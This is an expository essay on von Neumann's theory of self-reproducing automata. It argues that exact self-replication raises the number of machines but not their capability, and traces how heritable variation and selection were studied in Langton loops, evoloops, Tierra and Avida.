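# Machine self-replication and machine self-improvement: why copying is not getting better

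## Two questions about machines that make machines

A self-replicating machine builds a copy of itself, including the means to make further copies. A self-improving machine changes itself, or builds a successor, so that the result does its work better than before. A machine can do either without the other. The Hungarian-American scientist John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-replicating machines in the late 1940s, posed them as separate questions. He had an answer to the question about copying but left the one about improvement largely open, partly because he thought it still needed a clear definition.

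Von Neumann called copying "self-reproduction", which some later writers distinguish from "self-replication". Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, use "self-replication" for exact copying and "self-reproduction" for copying in which offspring can vary and pass the variation on. It is simpler to call both self-replication and treat heritable variation as a separate property that a copying machine may or may not have.

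### Capability and number

Two quantities distinguish self-replication from self-improvement. Capability, written c, is how well one machine performs a stated set of tasks. Number, written N, is how many machines of a kind exist or run at once. Giving the offspring and its parent the same tasks, with the same time, materials and computing power, shows which quantity has grown. If the offspring performs no better than its parent, only N has increased.

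Suppose a parcel-sorting machine copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same. After t days there are N = 2^t machines, so after ten days there are 1,024. Together they can sort 1,024 times as many parcels as the original could alone. But if the copying is exact, each machine's capability c is the same on the tenth day as on the first. If the original could not read a smudged label, none of the copies can either.

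The same arithmetic applies to software, with larger numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that "effective compute" (the product of hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency) grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so for each AI instance that can run today, the world could run more instances than there are people. This is a forecast about N, and Genewein and colleagues expect large economic effects from it even if the best systems stop improving. They treat large groups of AI instances and recursive improvement as separate pathways to superhuman AI, and consider it an open question how much more a group of identical copies can achieve than its individual members.

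Comparing offspring with their parent requires specifying the tasks they will be tested on. This is difficult for general-purpose software, since a new version may do better in one area and worse in another. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes this point and suggests machine-friendly IQ tests as an approximate measure. Parent and offspring also need equal resources, because a copy on a faster processor will finish sooner with no change in its design. Some differences between them are not improvements. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code to hide from detection software, which Yampolskiy classes as mere self-modification because the underlying algorithm stays the same.

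Self-improvement is a change that a machine makes in itself or its successor and that raises c. If there is no offspring, we compare the machine before and after the change. The improvement is recursive if it also raises the ability to make further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp objects. If the robot only updates its grasping from failed attempts, it gets better at grasping. But it may also find that its practice contains too few cases of objects slipping, change how it selects its practice, and keep that change for later training. It has then changed the process that produces its capability. To test whether this change helped, Han and colleagues propose training identical learners with the old and new procedures, using equal resources, and measuring which learner gains more.

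Self-improvement can easily reach a limit. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, but after a few more passes the gain is zero. In his view, adding hardware doesn't solve the problem, because a system that buys more memory is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might be.

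Other recent definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in detail but share this core. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about, so the survey classes systems that evolve under a fixed improvement loop as precursors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise separates changes that only persist from changes to the procedures that generate and evaluate later updates. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computers working together, not only a single program rewriting itself. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining it, in 2001 and 2007, as growth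 in the capacity to improve. None of these definitions requires the system to copy itself.

### Von Neumann's five questions

Von Neumann wanted a general theory of complicated automata that would cover both the human nervous system and the very large computers he expected people to build. He described a self-reproducing machine to a small group of friends in Princeton in June 1948, spoke on automata at the Hixon Symposium that September, and gave five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The machine in these early accounts floats among loose parts, picks them up and joins them together. He then moved, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, to an endless grid of square cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states. He worked on a manuscript about this version from the autumn of 1952 until some time in 1953 but never finished it. His colleague Arthur Burks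 edited the lectures and the manuscript, completed the design, and published the result after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

The manuscript, which forms Part II of the book, opens with five questions:

- (A) Logical universality: when can a class of automata perform every logical operation that finite means allow?
- (B) Constructibility: can one automaton build another out of suitable raw materials, and which automata can a given one build?
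- (C) Construction-universality: can a single automaton, with suitable attachments, build every other automaton?
- (D) Self-reproduction: can an automaton build others "exactly like it", and can it do further jobs besides, such as building some other prescribed machine?
- (E) Evolution: can automata that build automata progress from simpler types to more complicated ones? And, given a suitable definition of "efficiency", can they progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones?

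Von Neumann took the answer to (A) as known from Alan Turing's work on universal computing machines, and he promised to establish affirmative answers to (B), (C) and (D). He wrote that a similar answer to (E) would have limited relevance until someone stated the question less ambiguously, and he singled out the word "efficiency". He said only that his model might deal with (E) to some extent.

If the answer to (D) is yes, N can grow. (E) covers whether c can grow, and its two halves can have different answers, since a machine with more parts may work no better than a simpler one. Von Neumann had tried to connect the two halves in his 1949 lectures. He used "complication" to mean a thing's "potentiality to do things", or how involved its purposeful operations are, regardless of how involved the thing itself is. This is close to capability. But he conceded in the same lecture that nobody yet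 knew what complication was or how to measure it, and he fell back on counting parts as the crudest possible standard.

He argued that machines below some critical size can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, he thought, the building of machines by machines "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each one producing others more complex than itself. The condition "if properly arranged" is important, because sufficient size only makes such growth possible and something else has to arrange it.

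His discussion of (E) later in the same chapter takes up less than a page and contains two suggestions about what the something else might be. The first is a device inside the machine that revises the machine's own description, the coded instructions from which it builds its offspring, according to stimuli the machine has received. The offspring would then inherit something of the parent's experience. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding such a device and called it "a step in the right direction", but said it needed very considerable further analysis. He did not explain how the device would distinguish good revisions from bad ones, which requires some evaluator, whether a test, a contest or a person.

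The second suggestion is natural selection. Machines on the grid cannot easily move, so a growing family of copies spreads over the space around it and eventually runs into other active machines. Von Neumann had already noted that such collisions would cause unforeseeable malfunctions. He now added that his models produced conflicts between independent organisms, which the theory of natural selection treats as an important mechanism of evolution. He said the conditions for this to work "may be quite complicated ones, but they deserve study". Both suggestions add something to copying, learning in the first case and rival machines in the second.

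Von Neumann was interested in this question even though he treated it briefly. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, presents both self-reproduction and evolution as his means of getting automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* say his concern was how complexity could increase, and blame the posthumous book for the common impression that he was out to show how machines can reproduce. Sayama and Nehaniv divide his problem in a similar way. They think he explicitly solved the problem of how a machine can produce something as complex as itself, or more so. They think he also answered in principle how complexity can increase over many generations, but without describing an implementation in detail, and working examples did not appear until the 1990s. Their verdict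 concerns complexity, which is the first half of (E). To address the second half, efficiency, someone still has to specify what the machines are supposed to be good at.

### Four kinds of machine

Since copying and improving are independent, there are four possible combinations, and real examples exist of all of them.

| | Capability rises | Capability does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies itself** | Barricelli's game-playing number patterns (1960) | Langton's loop (1984) |
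| **Does not copy itself** | AlphaZero | A machine tool |

Von Neumann used the machine tool as an example. It is more complicated than the parts people make with it, and it makes neither another machine tool nor a better one.

Langton's loop is a pattern on a grid of cells. Christopher Langton, who founded the field of artificial life, derived it from von Neumann's design. Instructions circulate inside the loop, which follows them to build a second loop and also copies them into that loop, so that it can do the same. As Sayama and Nehaniv explain, the offspring are exact copies, so the grid fills with identical loops. Later researchers gave such loops more computing power, in some versions as much as a universal computer has, but the loops did not develop this power themselves and made no essential use of it in replicating.

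AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, raised c a long way without making copies of itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks ahead from them and finds better play than the network would alone. Training then pushes the network towards the results of the search, and the better network guides a better search. The design stays fixed throughout. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive improvement through data, but it probably doesn't meet the stricter definition that Han and colleagues use, because the training procedure never changes.

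The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli produced an early example of copying and improvement together. His "organisms" were patterns of numbers that copied themselves along a strip of computer memory. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his first version had only self-copying numbers and mutations, and he concluded that no amount of mutation would turn the numbers into anything more complex than plain numbers. He then changed the rules so that numbers could copy themselves only with the help of certain neighbours, and cooperating groups appeared. In experiments in 1959 and 1960, he made rival groups play a game, Tac Tix, whenever two of them tried to copy into the same place. Part of each pattern served as its strategy, and the result decided which pattern got the place. In several runs, the share of patterns that played with any skill rose. The results were uneven, though, and in at least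 one run a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's progress.

Unlike Langton's loop, Barricelli's patterns had heritable variation, meaning differences that pass from parent to offspring, and were subject to selection, because patterns with some traits left more copies than others. AlphaZero needed neither because it improved by learning. Capability can also rise through design search, in which people or machines generate designs, test them and keep the better ones.

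## Why a universal constructor's copy is no more capable than its parent

In von Neumann's 1949 design for a self-replicating machine, the offspring's whole plan comes from a tape that the parent already carries, and none of the parent's few units improves that plan.

### Building from a description

Von Neumann preferred to copy a machine from a written description rather than by inspecting the original piece by piece. He imagined a machine shop that could copy by inspection, but he thought this harder than necessary because the shop would have to turn the original into a list of parts and connections before it could build anything. He gave a more basic reason in his later manuscript. To inspect a working machine, a copier has to stimulate each part and observe the reaction, which may set off other parts and change the machine before the copier has finished. A written description stays the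 same during inspection. He also thought it very likely that any method of copying machines directly, without a description, would run into logical paradoxes.

The description of a machine X, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X), is a tape made from the same dozen or so kinds of loose parts as the machine. The tape is a chain of rigid girders. Each joint stores one binary digit, which is 1 if a girder sticks out to the side and 0 if none does. Von Neumann suggested that the tape should, at least at first, list the steps for building X in order instead of describing how the finished machine fits together.

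Three units work with the tape:

- A, the constructor, takes φ(X) and builds X out of the parts floating around it, using up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any tape and turns it into two identical tapes.
- C, the control unit, runs the other two in order. It has B duplicate φ(X), and then has A build X from one of the duplicates. Finally, it ties the remaining duplicate to X and cuts the pair loose.

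If A + B + C starts with the tape φ(X), it therefore produces X + φ(X), which is the machine X together with its own description. X can be any machine that the tape code can describe. Von Neumann got self-replication by choosing X = A + B + C:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The machine produces an exact copy of itself, including the tape, so the copy can repeat the process. The machine needs a description of itself, but von Neumann explained why this isn't circular. He had specified A and B before he chose X, and C gives the same commands whatever X is. The design of A + B + C is therefore complete before anyone writes its description, and adding the tape does not change the design.

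The formula leaves out what happens to the parent. In a note to von Neumann's lecture, Burks worked out that the parent ends up without a tape, since A uses up one duplicate and the offspring takes the other. The parent can't reproduce again, so the number of working replicators stays at one. If B makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one, and the number doubles.

The order of the steps can also vary without changing the offspring's design. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, Burks (1969) described the scheme again, with the machine building the offspring first and then copying the tape for it.

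In every version, the machine uses the description in two ways. Part A follows it as instructions, with each stretch of tape determining the next building step. Part B copies it without interpreting it, and would copy a tape of gibberish equally well. *From Idea to Reality* compares the machine to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy a manual that is itself built from Lego.

This double use avoids an infinite regress. In von Neumann's grid version, a machine fits into a rectangle of α by β cells, and its description has to give the state of every cell as well as six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. With punctuation, this takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 100 by 100 cells covers 10,000 cells but needs a tape of at least 20,012, so the tape can't fit inside the machine. If the tape also had to describe itself, it would have to be longer still, and the extra length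 would need describing too. B prevents this because it has a fixed size and can copy a tape of any length, so the tape only has to describe A, B and C. Von Neumann called copying "the decisive step" that makes reproduction possible without a loss of size or organisation.

### Where the offspring's complexity comes from

Von Neumann wanted to show that a machine can build another without any loss of complexity, and he accounted for the complexity at each step. Before combining the units, he conceded that neither A nor B had produced anything more complex than what it started with. A builds X only from a complete description of X, which is by any reasonable standard as complex as X. B turns one description into two, but he said that two copies of the same thing are "in no sense of higher order than the thing itself", and making the second copy requires an extra unit, B. He described C as "far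 from having any kind of creative or reproductive ability", since it only switches the other units on, ties things together and cuts them loose.

When the three units work together, a machine with its tape produces a copy of itself with the same tape. Von Neumann wanted this result because it shows that complexity doesn't have to fall from parent to offspring. But because the offspring is a copy, its complexity doesn't rise either.

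A universal constructor can build machines far larger than itself, but this is not a gain. As von Neumann explained in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, his lecture at the 1948 Hixon Symposium, the constructor needs instructions that are presumably even larger than the machine it builds, so something of the required size and complexity is present from the start. The copying automaton B can also produce objects larger than itself, but "since it can only copy", it needs an input exactly as large and complex as its output. Von Neumann compared B to a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one. He also compared the instructions to a gene and said that B, which adds nothing to what it copies, performs the fundamental act of reproduction.

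The constructor is powerful in the same way as Turing's universal computing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine, even a much more complicated one, if given a description of it. Von Neumann explained in his Illinois lectures that this is possible because more complex instructions can make up for a simpler machine. Both machines need someone to supply those instructions.

The important question about capability is therefore who or what writes a better description. Von Neumann's lecture includes a case where the offspring does have something that its parent lacked. Suppose that the parent is still A + B + C but its tape describes a machine with some extra equipment, D:

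(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

If D is useful, this step is an improvement, but one that came from whoever put D on the tape. The improvement happens only once, because the child matches its tape and so the grandchild is the same as the child.

Suppose each of the parcel sorters from earlier is a full A + B + C + D, where D reads the labels and gets 5 in every 100 wrong. After ten doublings there are 1,024 sorters, and each still misreads 5 labels in 100, so together they make 1,024 times as many mistakes as the first sorter did. An engineer then studies the errors, designs a label reader that gets only 1 in 100 wrong, and writes a tape for a sorter with the new reader.

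| | Sorters of this design (N) | Labels misread per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First sorter | 1 | 5 |
| After ten doublings | 1,024 | 5 |
| First sorter from the engineer's tape | 1 | 1 |
| After ten doublings of the new sorter | 1,024 | 1 |

Capability rises only in the third row. One of the old sorters builds the new one, but this isn't replication, because parent and offspring have different designs. The engineer could have left A, B and C off the tape and ordered only the new label reader, which would read labels just as accurately but never copy itself. Replication is still useful, since ten doublings turn one better sorter into 1,024 without further design work.

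The engineer could also be a machine. D can be any equipment, including a program that designs better label readers and writes their descriptions onto the tape. Each generation of sorters might then be better than the last, but the design program would be responsible for any improvement. If it were removed, B would keep copying the last description and the sorters would stop improving. The program doesn't need B to produce a better description, and A could still build one machine from it.

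A longer tape doesn't guarantee a better machine, since adding a thousand useless girders would make the label reader more complex without correcting a single error. Von Neumann's argument is about complexity, so by itself it doesn't prove anything about capability. For exact copies, a simpler argument works without a measure of complexity.

### Copying as a fixed point

A fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged. The number 1 is a fixed point of squaring, because 1 squared is 1, and squaring it a thousand times still gives 1.

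Let F be the operation of running a constructor with its tape until it releases its product. For the machine A + B + C, F turns (A + B + C) + φ(X) into X + φ(X). Let E be the case where X is the constructor itself, so that E = (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). Then:

F(E) = E

If we apply F to the offspring, and then to its offspring, we get E every time. After n generations the machine is Fⁿ(E) = E, so its capability is c(Fⁿ(E)) = c(E) for any n, whichever tasks c measures. The machine's speed, its reliability and any fault in its design also stay the same.

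If a machine's offspring is more capable than the machine itself in a fair comparison, then F has produced something other than E, and the offspring is not an exact copy. The argument assumes that copying is exact, and a random change to the tape would break that assumption. It also applies to each machine separately, so it leaves open what a large group of copies might achieve together.

Software offers a very small example of the same thing. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter named such programs after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. An English version might go like this:

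> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the same line. The words in quotation marks correspond to φ(X). Printing them without the marks produces the instruction, much as A builds the machine from its description, and printing them with the marks copies the text that the instruction works on, as B copies the description. Following the new line gives the same result, so the instruction gets no better at anything, however many times this is repeated.

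*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes quining as exactly the technique von Neumann used, although it also finds a fundamental difference between self-replicating programs and self-replicating constructors. One obvious difference is that a quine produces only text and depends on a computer to run it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about ordinary file copying, which relies on an operating system outside the file. Von Neumann's machine also has to build the equipment that reads the tape. This makes self-replication harder for a physical machine than for a program, but the product is still a fixed point.

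A program can print its own text, even though its author seems to need the finished text before writing it. The existence of such programs follows from a result that the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, now known as his second recursion theorem. In one form of the theorem, any mechanical procedure that turns programs into programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged, though it may change that program's text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that Kleene's proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program.

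*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses Kleene's recursion theorem to derive a self-reproducing machine in a few lines. A procedure can turn any program p into a program that only prints the text of p. By the theorem, some p behaves the same way as the program that prints p, so this p prints its own text.

Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its own text and then do anything computable with it. A program that just prints the text is a quine. Zhang and colleagues use the same technique to construct programs that simulate and modify their own code, and they argue that complete self-improvement requires this kind of access. But the theorem doesn't supply an improved version of the text, so a program that can rewrite itself still needs an evaluator to judge its changes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general,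 so any evaluator that always gives an answer will be wrong about some modifications.

### The critical size

Von Neumann said that the building of machines by machines can, "if properly arranged", become explosive above a critical size, which seems to conflict with the claim that a copy is no more capable than its parent. He was answering a puzzle about complexity that he had set out in his 1948 and 1949 lectures.

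Living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over long periods their descendants have become more complex. This contradicts what artificial machines suggest, which is that complexity must fall whenever one machine makes another. Von Neumann said in 1948 that the parent must in some way contain a complete description of its product, along with the equipment to interpret that description and carry it out. The parent therefore seems bound to be the more complicated of the two. In 1949 he called the increase in complexity seen in living things "one degree better than self-reproduction", so he was already treating it as something beyond copying.

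The critical size reconciles the two, since complexity has to fall only in machines below that size. The comparison with Turing's machine suggests why such a size should exist. A very simple machine can't perform certain operations, whatever its instructions. But at a definite, finite level of complexity, a machine can do anything that any such machine can do, given suitable instructions. The instructions can then become more complex without any change to the machine. In construction, this level corresponds to having a working A, B and C.

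The "explosive" passage describes what is possible above that size. Von Neumann used "synthesis" to mean the building of any machine by another, including self-replication. The explosion is in complexity, because each machine produces others that are "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". A population of identical sorters that doubles every day is also explosive in the ordinary sense, but no sorter in it has higher potentialities than its parent. Exact replication cannot produce the explosion von Neumann described, because that requires each generation to differ from the one before.

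Von Neumann didn't say what the proper arrangement would be, but his construction shows what it has to include. Suppose a machine X₀ is to build a more complex machine X₁, which in turn builds X₂, and so on. X₀ needs the description φ(X₁), X₁ needs φ(X₂), and something has to write each description. B can't do it, because given φ(X₀) it produces only more copies of φ(X₀). Each machine also needs enough parts and energy to build its successor. Von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts and set the energy problem aside.

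Von Neumann noticed the same need for new descriptions in living things. He found it inconceivable that the earliest organisms contained any description of their complex descendants, so the additional instructions must have appeared along the way. *From Idea to Reality* quotes a 1979 passage in which the physicist Freeman Dyson said that later biology had tended to confirm von Neumann's view. According to Dyson, evolution doesn't have to redesign the basic biochemical machinery as organisms become more complex, and only has to modify and extend the genetic instructions.

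Exact replication is the dividing line between decline and growth. Suppose we measure capability crudely, by counting parts. If every machine builds one with 90 per cent as many parts as itself, about 35 per cent are left after ten generations. If every machine builds one with 110 per cent as many, a machine in the tenth generation has about 2.6 times as many parts as the original. With exact replication, the number of parts never changes. Von Neumann's self-replicating machine was important to his argument because it proved that a machine can build another with no fewer parts than itself. The same machine could also build one with more parts if it had a tape describing something larger, but its ability to copy itself doesn't supply that tape.

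The critical size is uncertain. Von Neumann guessed that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum would be millions of parts, but he said he had no good estimate. *From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 figure of about 200,000 cells for the grid version of the machine and its tape. The two numbers aren't comparable because the first counts loose parts and the second counts squares on a grid. The grid figure is also for one design, which may not be the smallest possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold as the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. They also propose that language models may face a similar threshold for sustained self-improvement, but this is an analogy, and they have no measure of complexity for such models.

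Any estimate also depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that if the elementary parts are too elaborate, they already do the thing that needs explaining. Barricelli's numbers could copy themselves only because copying was built into the rules of their world. Crystals also repeat their pattern as they grow, with no constructor and no tape. Von Neumann noted that they are self-reproducing by any naive definition, but that nobody wants to count them. Replication alone therefore does not show that a system has passed the critical size. Passing it requires a constructor that could build something more complex if it had the description, and a crystal cannot use a description.

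## Heritable variation: how a copied description can come to describe something else

Since exact copying changes nothing, a line of machines can change only if somebody alters the tape or an accident occurs. Von Neumann considered both. He defined a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in the system and found that its effect depends on where it happens.

### Where a random change lands

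In the system (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D), the units A, B and C do the copying and D is any extra equipment, such as the label reader of a parcel sorter. In his 1949 lecture, von Neumann described three outcomes:

- A change in the machinery of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing completely. For example, the control unit may fail to start the other two at the right time, or fail to cut the offspring loose. Von Neumann called such a mutation lethal.
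- A change in the part of the tape that codes for A, B or C produces a modified offspring whose copying machinery doesn't work, so the offspring is sterile.
- A change in the part of the tape that codes for D produces an offspring with different equipment, D′. Its A, B and C are sound, so it can reproduce, and its own offspring inherit D′.

Only the change to D's description starts a new line:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

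This is the same step as the engineer's new tape for the parcel sorter, except that it happened by accident. The new machine is also a fixed point, so it will produce copies with D′ until the next accident.

A change to D itself, as opposed to its description, does not pass to the offspring, because neither A nor B inspects the parent's D. If a sorter's label reader gets bent, or a mechanic improves it, the offspring still get the reader that the tape describes.

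The effect of a copying error also depends on which of B's two duplicates contains it. If the error is in the duplicate that A uses up, the offspring is abnormal but has a correct tape, so any grandchildren are normal. If the error is in the duplicate that the offspring keeps, the offspring is normal and the change appears only in the grandchildren. This one-generation delay later caused trouble in experiments.

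Von Neumann wanted to make heritable mutation part of the definition of self-reproduction so that it would exclude growing crystals. He discussed the same kinds of mutation again in his later manuscript, for the grid version of the machine, and remarked that they were quite close to those found in nature.

### How much of the tape can vary

The share of the tape that describes D determines how many random changes the lineage can survive. Suppose A, B and C take 90,000 digits to describe, and one digit somewhere on the tape changes at random.

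| Digits for A, B and C | Digits for D | Chance that the change is heritable |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 810,000 | 90% |

These figures are based on von Neumann's treatment of every change to the description of A, B or C as sterilising. They are also based on the assumption that no change to D interferes with copying, which is too generous because some versions of D might jam the constructor.

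A longer D doesn't make reproduction safer. If B miscopies 1 digit in 100,000, it copies all 90,000 digits for A, B and C correctly about 41 per cent of the time, however long D is. The extra digits only add more harmless changes.

Here a "harmless" change is one that leaves the machine able to copy itself, even if it makes the label reader much worse. Suppose that of every 100 changes to D's description, 70 make no difference to reading labels, 29 make it worse and 1 makes it better. Since D's description takes up 10,000 digits, 1 in 1,000 changes anywhere on the tape gives a better sorter, and 29 in 1,000 give a worse one that reproduces equally well. B copies both kinds of tape with the same accuracy. Unless something favors the better readers, the sorters become more varied over the generations and, on average, worse at sorting.

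Sinapayen's *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata* describes this kind of accumulating variation. A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which a small neural network determines how each cell changes. Some patterns on these grids copy themselves with spontaneous changes that later copies inherit, although Sinapayen had not trained the networks to produce mutations. The descendants drift exponentially away from their ancestors, but drift does not lead towards any particular ability.

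Langton's loop, the self-copying pattern of 1984, belongs in the first row of the table. Its instructions describe only how to make another loop, so there is no D to vary. Salzberg and Sayama, in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise*, rank it no higher for heredity than trivial replicators, because neither can pass on any variation. The loop both follows and copies its instructions, but heritable variation also requires some part of the instructions that can change without stopping the copying. Langton knew this, and Sayama and Nehaniv quote his 1986 proposal to vary the part of the description that codes for extra machinery, as raw material for natural selection.

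In 1999, Hiroki Sayama published the evoloop, a loop that could evolve. He revised the rules of Langton's grid so that loops could keep working in more situations, and so that a loop in a situation the rules didn't cover would dissolve and free its space. When two loops collide, the instructions circulating inside them can change, and a loop that survives passes the changed instructions on. The rules are deterministic, so the same starting pattern always produces the same changes.

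Salzberg and Sayama report that the number of possible instruction sequences in an evoloop grows combinatorially with the size of the loop, and that each sequence has its own pattern of growth. Researchers had first thought that evoloops could vary only in size. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, the loops keep evolving long after they have shrunk to the smallest size. Evoloops show that heritable variation doesn't need a universal constructor, but they have shown only a limited increase in complexity, in hostile environments. The variation affects how they grow and survive, since they have no other task to get better at.

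### McMullin's network of possible machines

Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, argued in 2000 that the problem von Neumann was really trying to solve was the evolutionary growth of complexity, and that self-replication was part of his solution. As Salzberg and Sayama summarize the argument, a solution requires a class of machines specified in enough detail to show that they are purely mechanical. The class must cover a wide range of complexity, and pathways of construction must lead from its simplest machines to its most complex.

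McMullin writes u₀ for the general constructor (A + B + C) and m for whatever machinery accompanies it (D). Since A + B + C works the same way whatever D is, von Neumann's design gives a family of self-replicating machines, with one member for every D that does not interfere with the copying. D can be as simple or as complex as anything the constructor can build.

The pathways form a network in which each point is a machine and a line joins two machines if a single change to the tape turns one into the other. If D's description had only three binary digits, there would be eight machines, arranged like the corners of a cube, and three changes would lead from 000 to 111. Real pathways to greater complexity also need changes that lengthen the tape. Every machine along a pathway carries the same A + B + C, so it can reproduce until the next change occurs.

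In this way, the extra instructions that complex descendants need can build up along the path, one accident at a time.

The network shows that complexity can grow, but McMullin treated what would make it grow as a separate question. Suppose, for example, that D's description has 100 digits and a better D differs from it in 10 of them. A ten-step path connects the two, but the chance that ten random changes hit exactly those ten digits, in any order, is about 1 in 28 trillion. Selection could greatly improve these odds by preserving useful changes as they arise, but only if the machines along the path leave more offspring than their rivals. McMullin pointed out that a fixed network might severely limit the paths that selection can follow.

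He also stressed that growth in complexity does not require a general constructor. Simpler replicators may achieve some of it, as the evoloops do.

Nobody has tested any of this in an evolving population of von Neumann's own machines. According to Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, nobody ran a version of the machine until 1994, when Pesavento and Renato Nobili did so after extending the grid's rules to simplify the design. Salzberg and Sayama note that the computing demands kept Pesavento from completing even one cycle of self-reproduction. They also consider the machine extremely fragile, because contact between a parent and its newly active offspring would probably destroy both.

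Yinusa and Nehaniv (2011), in *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, later altered several digits at a time on the tape of such a machine and tracked the effects over subsequent generations. Sayama and Nehaniv report in their review that some changes made the offspring unviable or stopped reproduction partway, some were neutral and heritable, and some made the lineage more complex. This confirms that the pathways exist, but the experimenters chose the changes themselves, as the engineer with the new tape did. In 2024, Sayama and Nehaniv still listed Darwinian evolution in a population of von Neumann's constructors as an open problem.

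### Changes to the constructor

Von Neumann held that a change to the description of A, B or C leaves the offspring sterile. In *Who Needs Genomes?* (2001), McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp accept that this typically happens, but argue that some offspring with an altered constructor can still reproduce.

A uses a code to read the tape, and the tape also describes the part of A that contains this code. If that part of the description changes, the parent builds the offspring using the old code, but the offspring reads the same tape using the new one. The offspring will produce machines like itself only if the tape describes the same machine under the new code as it did under the old one.

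Suppose the code is a lookup table inside A, with one part in each numbered slot. Slot 7 holds a hook and slot 12 holds a girder, so a 7 on the tape means "hook" and a 12 means "girder". The tape also describes the table itself, using the number 7 for the contents of slot 7. If an error changes that number to 12, the offspring's table has a girder in slot 7. When the offspring reads the tape, 12 still means "girder", so its own offspring get the same altered table. The line breeds true as long as the machine needs no other hooks.

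An altered code also changes which machines a copying error can produce. In the original line, an error that turned a 12 into a 7 put a hook where a girder should be. In the new line the same error has no effect, because both numbers now mean "girder". McMullin and colleagues think this could matter for evolution in the long run. When machines reproduce by copying their own bodies directly, the set of variants that errors can produce from each machine is fixed. With a code that can change, that set can change too, so evolution may reach machines it couldn't reach before.

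McMullin and colleagues tested the idea in Tierra, a system created by the biologist Thomas Ray in which small programs copy themselves within a shared computer memory. Tierra's programs normally copy themselves directly, but the team started it with a program that had a separate tape, which it translated through a lookup table that was itself described on the tape. Some programs with mutated tables appeared and still bred true. To check that the code had changed, the team put a distant descendant's tape into the body of the original ancestor. The ancestor could not recreate the descendant from it, which confirmed the change and showed that von Neumann's rule has exceptions.

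The result was preliminary, and the experimenters gave no figures for how often it happened. They didn't expect these changes to open up significant new routes, because their code only swapped one instruction for another.

### Collapse in Tierra and degeneration in Avida

Later experiments with von Neumann's architecture in Tierra ran into a different problem, described in Baugh and McMullin's *The Emergence of Pathological Constructors When Implementing the von Neumann Architecture* (2012). The starting program had a table of 32 entries. With all sources of random change switched off, it filled the memory with a stable population of identical programs, as the fixed-point argument predicts.

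With random changes switched on, the population soon filled up with programs that built useless offspring. Switching off each source of change in turn pointed to the deletion of whole segments as the cause. If a large piece of the tape goes missing during copying, the offspring still has a working body, because the damage doesn't affect the body until the next generation. Its shortened tape takes less time to process, so it builds very quickly, but everything it builds is defective. When several such constructors arose at about the same time, their defective offspring could displace every working program, and the population collapsed. Programs that copy themselves directly are much less prone to this, since a large deletion damages the copying instructions at once.

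One possible remedy comes from biology, where offspring do most of the decoding themselves as they develop. If programs did the same, one with a damaged tape would immediately get a damaged body and would not reproduce.

In Avida, a similar system in which each program has its own processor and memory on a grid, von Neumann's architecture disappeared for another reason. In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa designed a starting program with a tape and a lookup table, hoping to watch the code evolve. Instead, the line consistently degenerated, fairly quickly, into ordinary programs that copy themselves directly, with no separate tape and no code. They were surprised that a single mutation could cause this.

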